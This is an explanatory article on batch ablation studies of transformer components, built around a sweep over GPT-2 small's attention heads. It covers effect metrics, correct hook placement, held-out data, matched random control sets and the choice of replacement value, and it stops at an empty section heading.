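# Batch intervention studies on neural network components: how sweeps of single edits are designed, controlled and compared with activation patching

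## What is a batch intervention study?

A batch intervention study is an experiment on a trained neural network in which researchers apply the same kind of edit to one part at a time and compare how much each edit changes the network's behaviour. For example, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) switches off each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, one at a time and records how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The experimenter then tries to infer from the 144 measurements which heads the task depends on.

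"Batch intervention study" is a description, not an established name. Researchers mostly call these experiments ablation studies, and sometimes knockouts or screens, words borrowed from genetics. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "component attribution" for any method that scores each internal part of a model by its contribution to an output. Some of those methods use gradients or fit a linear approximation, while a batch intervention study changes each part and measures the effect on the output.

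### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. A *forward pass* is one complete computation, from these vectors through every layer to a score for each possible next token. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers in this computation. They vary with the input, while the weights stay as training set them.

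At each token position the network keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. A standard layer does this twice, once with attention and once with an MLP block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the sum that results. With $h_0$ for the initial token vectors, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

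$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big)$$

where $h'_k$ is the stream halfway through layer $k$, after attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) This additive structure is what makes removal such a natural experiment, since taking out a component means replacing one term of a sum. But the later terms are themselves functions of the stream. Change the term for layer 3 and every term from there on may change with it, so the experimenter always measures the removal together with the rest of the network's response to it.

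Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several *attention heads* that run in parallel. At each position a head compares a query vector, computed there, with key vectors computed at the positions it has access to, and a softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. Last comes the *output projection*, a matrix $W_O$ that converts the average into a vector of the stream's own size. Program code usually stacks the averages $r^1, r^2, \ldots$ from all heads and multiplies the whole stack by one large matrix, which makes it look as if the heads had no separate outputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result:

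$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_i W_O^{i}\, r^{i}$$

Each head therefore adds its own output to the stream, and an experimenter can delete that output without changing those of the other heads in the same layer.

An *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block* works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, typically producing a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size. The entries of the long vector are the block's *neurons*. Heads, MLP blocks, whole layers and neurons are all *components*, which are parts of the network that an experimenter can edit separately. The list is somewhat more complicated for newer models. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 has mixture-of-experts layers, in which only some of many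 parallel MLP blocks run for any given token.

### Interventions, ablations and sweeps

To overwrite an activation, the experimenter's code runs the forward pass up to a chosen point, replaces the values there, and lets the remaining layers compute from the new ones. The weights don't change, and the next run is normal again. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) list several software libraries for this, including TransformerLens and NNsight. They observe that TransformerLens tends to lead people to study heads, neurons and layers because it has built-in support for editing them.

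An *intervention* is any such forced setting of an internal value. Mueller and colleagues borrow the notation $do(a = \tilde a)$ from causal inference to show that the experimenter has set $a$ to a value it would not have taken by itself. An *ablation* is an intervention that replaces a component's output with a value carrying no information about the current input, or with the output from an unrelated input. The replacement can be zeros or the component's average output, for example, and the choice can change which components look important. A *sweep* applies the same kind of edit to each component of a chosen set in turn, with the same prompts and measure of behaviour. A sweep over all the heads in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads takes $L \times H$ separate evaluations (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*).

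### Putting a number on the effect

A sweep needs a metric, a single number for how well the network did on a prompt. Two are common, and both start from the *logits*, the raw scores that the network assigns to the possible next tokens. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The *log-probability* of the correct token is the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to it. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about −0.7 when it is 0.5, and about −4.6 when it is 0.01. A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.25 lowers the log-probability by the same amount as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01.

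The *logit difference* is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of one particular wrong token. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, because the softmax denominators cancel. The logit difference and the log-probability of the correct token can disagree. Suppose the 
prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", with "are" as the correct continuation and "is" as the wrong one. A head that signals that a verb is due, regardless of number, may raise both logits equally. Ablating it would then lower the log-probability of "are" but leave the logit difference unchanged. The logit difference is therefore better for studying how the network handles agreement, but it can miss other components that help produce the word "are".

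The *effect* of a component $c$ is the metric in the unedited network minus the metric after the edit, averaged over $N$ prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_N$:

$$E_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,m(x_n) - m\big(x_n \mid do(a_c = \tilde a_c)\big)\Big]$$

A positive effect means the network did worse without the component. Papers differ in the order of subtraction. Mueller and colleagues use unedited minus edited in their equation but the opposite order in the figure that illustrates it. The tables in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) list edited minus unedited, so a harmful removal appears as a negative number. Averaging can also hide a component's effects, because a removal that lowers performance by one unit on half the prompts and raises it by one unit on the other half has an average effect of zero.

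### An example with four heads

Suppose a small network has four heads, A to D, and the experimenter runs 200 sentences like the one about the keys. Unedited, the network gives the correct verb a mean log-probability of −0.50. The experimenter then ablates each head in turn (the figures are invented):

| Head ablated | Mean log-probability | Effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.52 | 0.02 | 3 |
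| B | −2.10 | 1.60 | 1 |
| C | −0.90 | 0.40 | 2 |
| D | −0.35 | −0.15 | 4 |

The effect of head B is −0.50 − (−2.10) = 1.60. The geometric mean probability of the correct verb drops from about 0.61 to about 0.12, a factor of about five. Head D has a negative effect, so the network does slightly better on these sentences without it. D would rank above A by absolute size, so a study has to state which ordering it uses.

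The experiment shows that, on these prompts and with this replacement value, ablating B hurts the network's performance more than ablating any of the other three heads. This causal finding is fairly narrow and leaves open what B computes. B might track whether the subject is plural, or it might do something that every English sentence needs, in which case it would rank first on any task. (*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* guards against this by also testing its selected heads on simple addition problems.) Some of the 1.60 effect may come from the strange value that the edit put in B's place. Head A may still be active despite its effect of only 0.02, because another head may do the same work and compensate when A is ablated. The four effects sum to 1.87, but ablating all four heads at once would not necessarily have an effect of that size.

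### Why researchers intervene at all

For some years, researchers mostly observed networks without intervening on them, which is easier. They often used *probes*, small classifiers trained to recover some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, and in practice networks sometimes don't use it.

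Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a clear example of the difference between what a probe can decode and what affects a network's answer. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, gives each patch its own vector, and here makes its prediction from one additional vector, the CLS token. In the final layers, a linear probe could recover the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count (a technique called activation patching) did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from an object's patch, but copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and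 Chang suggest that attention carries the count to the CLS token in the middle layers and that the copies left in the patches go unused, though they call this interpretation preliminary. The study used one small network and synthetic images. The middle-layer result is also the weaker of the two, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. This limitation doesn't affect the final-layer result, since the probe did recover the count there.

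Evidence from other networks supports the same conclusion. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes recovered many task variables from its internal states, but deleting the directions the probes found did about as much damage as deleting random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this kind of test to "amnesic probing", which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They removed the information a probe had found and checked whether behaviour suffered. They found that a property's importance to the task need not correlate with how well a probe detects it.

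Researchers similarly reassessed attention weights. Early studies often treated them as an explanation because they show which tokens a head draws on. Kadem and Zheng recount that Jain and Wallace (2019) then produced the same predictions from radically different attention patterns, and that Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing highly weighted tokens often changed little.

### Where the method comes from

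Batch intervention studies use the same reasoning as lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. The weakness of this reasoning was well known in neuroscience. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with faulty video output, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She rightly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she is no closer to understanding how a computer works.

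Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this experiment on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, from a wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three "behaviours", the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining few hundred transistors were needed by only one game, and a naive reader of the data would conclude that some transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong.

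Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading". The transistors really are necessary for those games, but each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that those games happen to use and others do not. They suggest that they might have learned more from the lesions if they had been able to make the chip perform a single mathematical operation over and over. This advice is much easier to follow with language models, because a researcher can write prompts that differ in only one respect.

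Researchers were already pruning artificial networks around 1990, in some cases to make them small enough for a person to read, according to Mueller and colleagues. The sweep over attention heads dates from 2019, when Michel and colleagues took a trained English-to-French translation model and set each head's output to zero, one head at a time. Zeroing a head changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence. For four of those eight, quality went up. The largest change was about half a point of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, from a starting value of 36.05. Heads that mattered on one test set also tended to matter on a second set from a different domain, with a correlation above 0.5.

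To test whether almost all heads are dispensable, Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that a gradient-based score rated least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads before performance fell sharply, and BERT, a language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40%. Most heads could therefore be removed individually but not all at once, which a list of single-head effects cannot show.

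Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, often appear beside Michel and colleagues as a second head-removal study, but theirs was not a sweep. They attached a learnable gate to every encoder head of a translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates, so that the network shed heads while the remaining ones adapted. On one English–Russian dataset it could lose 38 of 48 heads for a drop of 0.15 BLEU. That answers a different question, namely how few heads the encoder can manage with once it has had time to adjust, and some surviving heads did take on additional functions along the way. The last heads to go were those with a recognisable job, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject. (Kadem and Zheng's review has the heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important, which is the reverse of what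 Voita and colleagues report.)

A year later, Vig and colleagues systematically computed the effects of individual neurons and attention heads, using the definitions of causal mediation analysis. Mueller and colleagues credit that work with making the approach popular.

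## How is a sweep designed and run, step by step?

The decisions an experimenter makes before the first run mostly determine what a sweep can show. This section follows those decisions in order, using the sweep over GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* as an example. The main run takes about 200 seconds on one Apple processor, and Huang shows at several points how a different decision would have changed the conclusion.

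### The claim and the components

Huang distinguishes five claims of increasing strength: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. A sweep can establish an intervention effect by showing that ablating the chosen heads lowers performance on new examples more than ablating comparable heads does. To establish a specific causal contribution, the experimenter must also test a second task and show that the ablation mainly harms the task under study. Establishing a mechanistic role, or what the heads compute, requires other kinds of experiment.

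The claim that "these heads handle the image" can mean that the model needs the heads or that the heads can control its answer. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested both meanings on sets of about 100 heads in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. To test the first, they *masked* a set so that its heads could no longer attend to the image. To test the second, they *steered* the set, forcing its heads to attend to one region of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking some of the sets lowered the probability of the right answer far more than masking random sets did, but no set steered the answers better than random sets from the same layers.

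Average effects are enough to describe which heads matter, but someone who plans to apply an edit also needs to know how much its effect varies between prompts. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) looked for groups of heads in GPT-2 small whose removal would lower a logit difference by a chosen amount, such as one unit. A group that lowers it by zero on half the prompts and two on the other half has the right average effect but misses the target on every prompt. In one of Erramilli's tests, selecting groups by their exact average effects found the best available group in only 3 of 30 cases.

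The experimenter next chooses which components to edit. Huang ablates all 144 heads, so none are excluded in advance. In a larger model, the experimenter may want a shortlist. Erramilli ranked the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B by how strongly they attended to the word the model had to copy, and ablated only the top 32 individually. This saves a lot of computing, but heads that rank low never get tested.

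Such rankings are quite sensitive to how attention is measured. Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads by their attention to the relevant part of an image, and varied the token positions at which they read that attention. Changing only the positions kept a median of 49 of the top 100 heads, whereas rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99. The model needed the heads found by reading attention at the question's tokens, but heads found at the last token of the prompt made no detectable difference in that model. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, saw something similar in three audio language models after ranking heads in two ways from the same forward passes. One ranking used the amount of attention a head paid to the speaker in question, and the other used that amount as a share of the head's attention to all the audio. The two rankings shared 69, 37 and 4 of their top 100 heads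 in the three models.

### Where the edit goes

Experimenters usually edit activations with a *hook*, a function that the software library calls just before or just after a module runs. It is easy to put the hook in the wrong place. In GPT-2 small, for example, the output projection $W_O$ takes in 768 entries at each token position, 64 from each of a layer's 12 heads, and mixes them into 768 entries for the residual stream.

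An obvious way to "zero head $h$" is to take the vector that the attention module returns and set the $h$-th block of 64 entries to zero. The program runs without complaint, because 768 entries divide neatly into 12 blocks after the projection as well as before it. After the projection, though, the blocks no longer correspond to heads. As before, $r^i$ is head $i$'s output before the projection and $W_O^i$ its block of the matrix. If $P_h$ keeps the $h$-th block of 64 entries and discards the rest, the two edits remove

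$$\text{correct: } W_O^{h}\, r^{h} \qquad\qquad \text{naive: } P_h \sum_{i=1}^{12} W_O^{i}\, r^{i}$$

The naive edit deletes 64 entries from the contribution of every head in the layer and leaves the other 704 entries of head $h$'s contribution unchanged. To remove a single head, the experimenter attaches the hook to the input of the output projection and zeroes head $h$'s block there, before the projection mixes the heads.

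Huang found the naive version in an existing codebase and ran both versions on the same examples. Across the 144 heads, the two edits' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The effects differed by an average of 0.067 nats (units of log-probability using the natural logarithm). Huang calls this difference comparable to the effect of the most important heads. That seems generous, since those heads' effects average about 0.41 nats, but the difference is more than twice the average effect of a head in this model. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no heads in common. Nobody seems to have counted how many published sweeps contain the error.

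The naive results would not have looked suspicious. They include large and small effects and produce a ranking, as a correct sweep does. For that reason Huang's code runs a set of tests on a small GPT-2 configuration before the experiment begins. They check that

- the correct hook zeroes exactly the requested head's block at the input of the projection and changes nothing else there;
- the network's original output returns exactly when the code removes the hook;
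- the naive hook changes the logits while leaving the input of the projection as it was.

As the last test shows, checking that an edit changes the output isn't enough, because the naive hook would pass. This check does catch edits that do nothing, which also happen. Das reports that Prasad and colleagues biased a driving model's attention and found that their edit had never reached one of the model's pathways. Before using any numbers, Das's code therefore confirms that attention differs with and without the hook.

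The correct location has different names in different models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses the same kind of hook on several newer models, where the projection is called `attention.dense` in the GPT-NeoX family and `self_attn.o_proj` in Llama-style models.

The experimenter must also choose the token positions for the edit. When Kadir and Sonntag masked one set of heads at every position, the damage score (a difference in probability) was 0.126. Masking the same heads only at the tokens of the question and the answer options gave 0.140, and masking them only at the last token gave 0.000. An experimenter who had made the edit only at the last token would have concluded that the model did not need these heads.

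There remains the replacement value. Huang uses zeros, so part of any effect may be an artefact of the edit.

### The prompts

Huang's target task is copying. Each example lists four words, then repeats the list without the last word. In an invented example, "apple river chair stone. apple river chair" should be followed by "stone". Earlier research linked this ability to *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Huang generated 200 examples from common English words that GPT-2 represents as one token each.

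A tokenizer sometimes merges the last characters of a question with the first characters of the answer, so the program scores the model at the wrong position. Huang's code checks that the question's tokens stay the same when the answer is added, and replaces any example that fails.

The off-target task is addition. It has 200 prompts of the form "Q: 7+12=", with numbers from 1 to 20. Huang uses these prompts only at the end and never to choose heads.

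Artificial prompts let the experimenter hold everything constant except the feature of interest, but heads that matter for random word lists may not matter for ordinary text. Xu tested this in OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, by selecting four heads on random token sequences and then ablating them on web text. At positions where the next word had appeared earlier, this reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. Huang did not run a comparable test.

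### A metric with room to move

GPT-2 small copies the right word in 99.5% of Huang's examples and gets 0.0% of the additions right. Accuracy is a poor metric at both extremes. On addition it can't fall any further, so every head would appear to have no effect. An ablation lowers accuracy on copying only if it puts another word in first place. Suppose the correct word has a probability of 0.60 and its closest rival 0.20. An ablation that lowers the correct word to 0.35 and raises the rival to 0.30 leaves accuracy unchanged, even though the correct word's lead has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.05.

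In log-probability, this loss is a drop of 0.54 nats. Huang therefore gives the model the correct answer one token at a time, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and uses the total as the metric. The unedited model averages −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on addition (probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.0006), and an edit can move either average up or down.

The addition task is still a poor one because GPT-2 small can't add, and an ablation can't damage an ability the model lacks, whatever the metric. A change in the log-probability of the right sum only shows that the model's guesses have shifted.

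Floor effects can also change the interpretation of studies on newer models. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) zeroed growing numbers of heads and MLP blocks in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, starting with those that ranked highest for a task. When the models had to choose the definition of a medical term from five options, their accuracy fell from 76.1% and 74.1% to chance level, 20%, by the time 20 components had been removed. Removing random components lowered accuracy much less. When the models had to judge whether a term was jargon, a yes-or-no question, they began at only 58.8% and 53.1%, so accuracy had little room to fall. Removing top-ranked components and removing random ones produced similar shallow declines. Keng and Sun suggest that this judgement draws on many components together, which may be right, but the low starting accuracy could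 also explain the similarity.

Xu's results for OLMo 1B have the same weakness. The unedited model completed 20 of 2,000 synthetic sequences correctly (1.00%). Ablating three selected heads reduced this to one, which looks like a large effect when expressed as a percentage. Ablating three random heads from the same layers raised accuracy to 2.20%, a larger change than the one Xu attributes to the selected heads, though in the opposite direction.

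### Discovery data and held-out data

When an experimenter picks the heads with the five largest of 144 measured effects, those effects will tend to be large partly by chance, because of the particular prompts used. Their average on those same prompts will therefore be too high. To avoid this bias, the experimenter can choose heads on one part of the data, the *discovery* set, and measure their effects on *held-out* data that wasn't used to choose them. Huang divided the copying examples into two sets of 100 before measuring any head.

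The code then ablates each head in turn, running all the examples as one batch, which gives 144 average effects for each half of the data.

The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery set were heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0 (the first layer), head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11 (the last layer). The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed on the held-out set (rank correlation 0.974), so sampling noise had little effect on it.

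However, both halves contain lists of four words from the same pool in the same format, so the high correlation does not show that the ranking would hold for longer lists or ordinary prose. Kadir and Sonntag's rankings were almost identical across two halves of the data but changed greatly when they phrased the question differently. Das also ranked heads twice on separate recordings, found that 94 of the 100 heads were the same both times, and treats this only as a measure of precision. Huang divided the data only one way, and so can't tell whether another division would have produced the same five heads.

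Some studies need to divide their prompts into more than two groups. Erramilli split 1,536 prompts for Qwen2.5-7B into separate groups for computing average activations, shortlisting heads, choosing among them, confirming the choice, measuring combinations of heads and testing predictions. Erramilli assigned each prompt to a group using a computed code, not the model's score on that prompt.

### Drawing the control sets

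An effect measured on held-out data still needs a comparison, because ablating any five heads might have lowered the log-probability by as much. To check this, researchers ablate a *matched control set* of randomly chosen components, equal in number to those under study and often from the same layers.

Huang already has an effect $E_c$ for every head, so a control set costs nothing to evaluate. The score of any set $S$ of five heads is the average

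$$T(S) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c\in S} E_c$$

For the random controls, the program draws five different heads from all 144, computes the average and repeats this 1,000 times. For the layer-matched controls, it draws three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, excluding the five chosen heads. This leaves 9 heads to draw from in layer 0 and 11 in each of the other two layers, which gives 10,164 possible sets. The program again samples 1,000 of them.

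The program has to draw all three heads from layer 0 together, because independent draws could put the same substitute in one control set two or three times. It also has to exclude the chosen heads, which could otherwise appear in their own control sets.

The results on held-out data were clear:

| Set of five heads | Average effect (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
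| Random controls | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Layer-matched controls | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

An effect of 0.412 nats means that ablating one of these heads typically multiplies the probability of the correct word by about 0.66. None of the 1,000 random or 1,000 layer-matched sets reached that average. Huang computes the p-value as $(k+1)/(B+1)$, where $k$ of the $B$ control sets do at least as well as the chosen one, so the result is 1/1001, or about 0.001, for each comparison. DistilGPT2 gave the same pattern, with 0.586 nats for its chosen heads against 0.080 and 0.054. (Testing the 144 heads individually would also require a correction for the number of tests.)

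Because $T(S)$ averages five separate ablations, the conclusion concerns the heads individually, not what happens when all five are off at once.

### Do the heads matter for this task in particular?

To test for specificity, Huang subtracts the heads' average effect on addition from their average effect on copying. The difference is 0.139 nats. Since the copying effect is 0.412 nats, ablating these heads must also lower the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds as much. The random sets have a mean difference of 0.011 nats, but they vary widely, and about one in thirteen has a difference at least as large as that of the chosen heads (p = 0.078).

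Huang committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 examples per task, instead of reporting this result as a trend. The heads chosen in that run again had a larger effect on copying than both kinds of control, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and more than a quarter of the random sets matched it (p = 0.274). For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports an intervention effect but not a specific causal contribution.

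The location of the heads is consistent with a more general role. Three of the five are in layer 0, where attention can use only the token and position vectors, and many tasks could depend on what such heads extract. This is speculation, though, and the result was different in DistilGPT2, where the gap between tasks was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it. The addition task is also a weak comparison because neither model can add.

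A better off-target task has a similar format to the target task and is one the model can do. Keng and Sun used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, which they rewrote in the same two-option format as their jargon questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 81.6% of them right. Nine components ranked in the top 50 for recognising both medical and materials-science jargon but not in the top 50 for BoolQ. The ranking used each component's direct contribution to the answer, so ablating the nine would be a natural next test.

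Kadir and Sonntag built the comparison into the metric. They asked which of four objects an image showed, and measured how much masking a set of heads lowered the probability of the right answer. They then subtracted the drop for the same question with an unrelated image, but this second drop was close to zero, so subtracting it made little difference. A more informative check was masking sets they expected to cause general damage, including entire layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. These scored at most 0.025, against about 0.125 for the heads they had found.

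GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 are both small models from 2019 with the same basic architecture, and Huang used only zero as a replacement value, so the exact effects may not carry over to current models. The hook error can still occur in any transformer that mixes its heads in an output projection. Current models also still need controls, and several other studies from 2026 show how much the results depend on how the experimenter chooses them.

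### How other studies match their controls

Huang can use 1,000 control sets because each is an average of numbers already computed. Most other studies edit a whole set of heads at once, so they use far fewer control sets because each one needs a new run of the model.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared language models with people on questions about everyday events. They zeroed the heads that responded most to incidental content, such as whether an object was a painting or a mountain, which made the answers of the Gemma model they studied less like people's. Ablating the same number of random heads had a smaller effect. But they did not match the random heads to the content-sensitive heads by layer. They report that the content-sensitive heads tend to come earlier in the network than the heads that respond to abstract relations, so some of the difference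 could be due to depth.

| Study | Edit | Controls matched on | Control draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* | zeroing heads one at a time | number; number and layer | 1,000 of each kind |
| Kadir and Sonntag | masking or steering a set | number per layer, sometimes also attention to the image | 20, 250 for two sets, 1 in some further tests |
| Das | steering a set | range of layers, or number per layer | 1 in many comparisons, 3 to 10 in others |
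| Xu | zeroing a set | number per layer | 1, with 8 more in a later check |
| Studdiford and Lupyan | zeroing a set | number | 5 for each set size |
| Erramilli | replacing a set of eight with average outputs | layer, shared keys and values, attention pattern, output size | one matched head for each chosen head |

A single random control set can be misleading. Das steered 29 heads in Ultravox, one of the audio models, towards a chosen speaker, and compared them with five random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. Steering the random sets succeeded on 0.8% to 65.0% of trials, depending on the set. In another audio model, Qwen2-Audio, the success rates for five random sets of 34 heads were all between 13.3% and 15.8%. Das found no simple rule for when the spread would be large. Using bigger sets halved it in Ultravox but increased it in Qwen2-Audio.

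Xu had the same problem with Pythia 1B. Ablating one random control set raised copying accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more random sets averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%, and Xu could not explain why the first was so extreme. Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. That rule is hard to defend, because another draw could have a large effect even if the first had a small one.

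Whether the spread matters depends on the size of the effect being tested. Kadir and Sonntag's single steering controls ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, wide enough to make an ordinary set of heads look special or useless. Their masking controls all stayed close to zero, and the two strongest sets lay 17 and 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. Twenty random sets would have shown the same separation, but the p-value could not have gone below 1/21, or 0.048, which leaves no room to correct for testing 12 sets.

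Matching controls by layer range is looser than matching the exact number of heads in each layer, and the results can differ. On Ultravox, Das's two controls matched by layer range both steered better than eight of the ten matched on every layer. Erramilli matched more closely, pairing each of eight selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B with another head from the same layer. Each partner shared the selected head's keys and values and was as close as possible to it in attention pattern and output size, but had little tendency to find and copy earlier tokens. On 256 new prompts, editing the selected heads did much more damage than editing their partners. Close pairing rules out more alternative explanations than a random draw, but using one partner per head doesn't show how much the controls vary.

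Xu adds an upper bound by ablating all the heads in the layers that contain the selected heads. If ablating a few selected heads does nearly as much damage as ablating all of them, while ablating random heads does little, the effect is concentrated in the selected heads. But ablating random heads sometimes does substantial damage too. In OLMoE, ablating four selected heads reduced copying accuracy from 4.80% to zero, and ablating four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.30%. Xu attributes the drop from random ablation to other copying heads in those layers.

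### What to fix before the run

Each of these choices gives the experimenter a chance to try several options and keep the one with the best result. Huang fixed the data split before computing any effects and selected the top five heads on the discovery set for both models. The program records the random seeds and software versions with every result, and repeat runs of all three experiments reproduced the saved numbers exactly. The choice of five heads is still arbitrary. Kadir and Sonntag recommend testing a range of set sizes. In their study, the damage was below 0.05 when 20 to 60 heads were masked and between 0.09 and 0.20 when 100 to 160 were masked.

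Thresholds need the same care. Xu counts a head as part of the copying circuit if its attention to the relevant token is at least 50 times what uniform attention would give. That figure came from Pythia 410M. In Pythia 1B it selects three heads, and ablating them reduces accuracy to 0.25%. Lowering the threshold to 30 selects six heads, and ablating those reduces accuracy to 0.05%. The lower threshold doubles the reported size of the circuit but makes only a slight difference to accuracy.

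Erramilli also planned to stop before examining any heads if the unedited Qwen2.5-7B chose the right word from three candidates on fewer than 95% of prompts. The model reached 92.97%, so Erramilli ended that version of the experiment without looking at any attention or ablation results. The next version kept only prompts on which the model already chose correctly and gave the right word at least four times the average probability of the two wrong ones. Of 3,072 new prompts, 2,612 qualified. The findings apply only to prompts of that kind. This restriction matters because, over the unfiltered prompts, the right word was the model's top choice among all possible tokens only 24.45% of the time.

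Erramilli saved both plans in a private, dated record before seeing the outcomes. Erramilli acknowledges that this documents the order of events but is weaker than registering the plans with an independent body. In the GPT-2 experiments, an audit found that the scoring code had allowed a different group of heads for each prompt, chosen with knowledge of the outcome, although the plan called for one group throughout. Erramilli corrected the code before opening the validation and test results, and left the prompts, candidate groups and predictions unchanged.

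## What should replace the activation that is removed?

When an experimenter removes a head's output, the code must supply another vector in its place because the later layers still need an input. Huang used zeros in a sweep of GPT-2 small, while Erramilli used average outputs. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), this choice affects the results, but papers often don't state it explicitly.

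### Four kinds of ablation

Let $a(x)$ be a component's output on prompt $x$, and let $\mathcal D$ be the *reference set*, the prompts from which the experimenter computes or draws replacements. The four main kinds of ablation overwrite $a(x)$ with a value $\tilde a$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & \tilde a = 0\\
\text{mean:}\quad & \tilde a = \mu = \mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\,[a(x')]\\
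\text{resample:}\quad & \tilde a = a(x'),\quad x'\sim\mathcal D \text{ drawn independently of } x\\
\text{optimal:}\quad & \tilde a = a^* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathcal L\big(M(x \mid do(a=v)),\, M(x)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In the last line, $M(x)$ is the unedited network's prediction, and the loss $\mathcal L$ measures how far the edited network's prediction is from it.

These edits test different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during reasoning training, splits a head's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the input, $a(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, so it shows the effect of deleting the head, as in pruning. Mean ablation keeps only $\mu$, which tests whether the network needs the output to vary. Resample ablation keeps the variation but takes it from another prompt, which tests whether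 the output has to match the current prompt. Optimal ablation shows how well the network could perform if the component's output were replaced with the best possible fixed value.

If a head adds the same vector to the stream on every prompt, zeroing it may do a lot of damage when later layers rely on that vector, but the other three ablations have no effect. Whether the head counts as important therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

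In all four cases the replacement carries no information about the current prompt. Adding random noise to the activation, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022, leaves some of that information in place. Activation patching also leaves some in place when the activation is copied from a prompt chosen to closely resemble the current one.

### How much each edit disturbs the network

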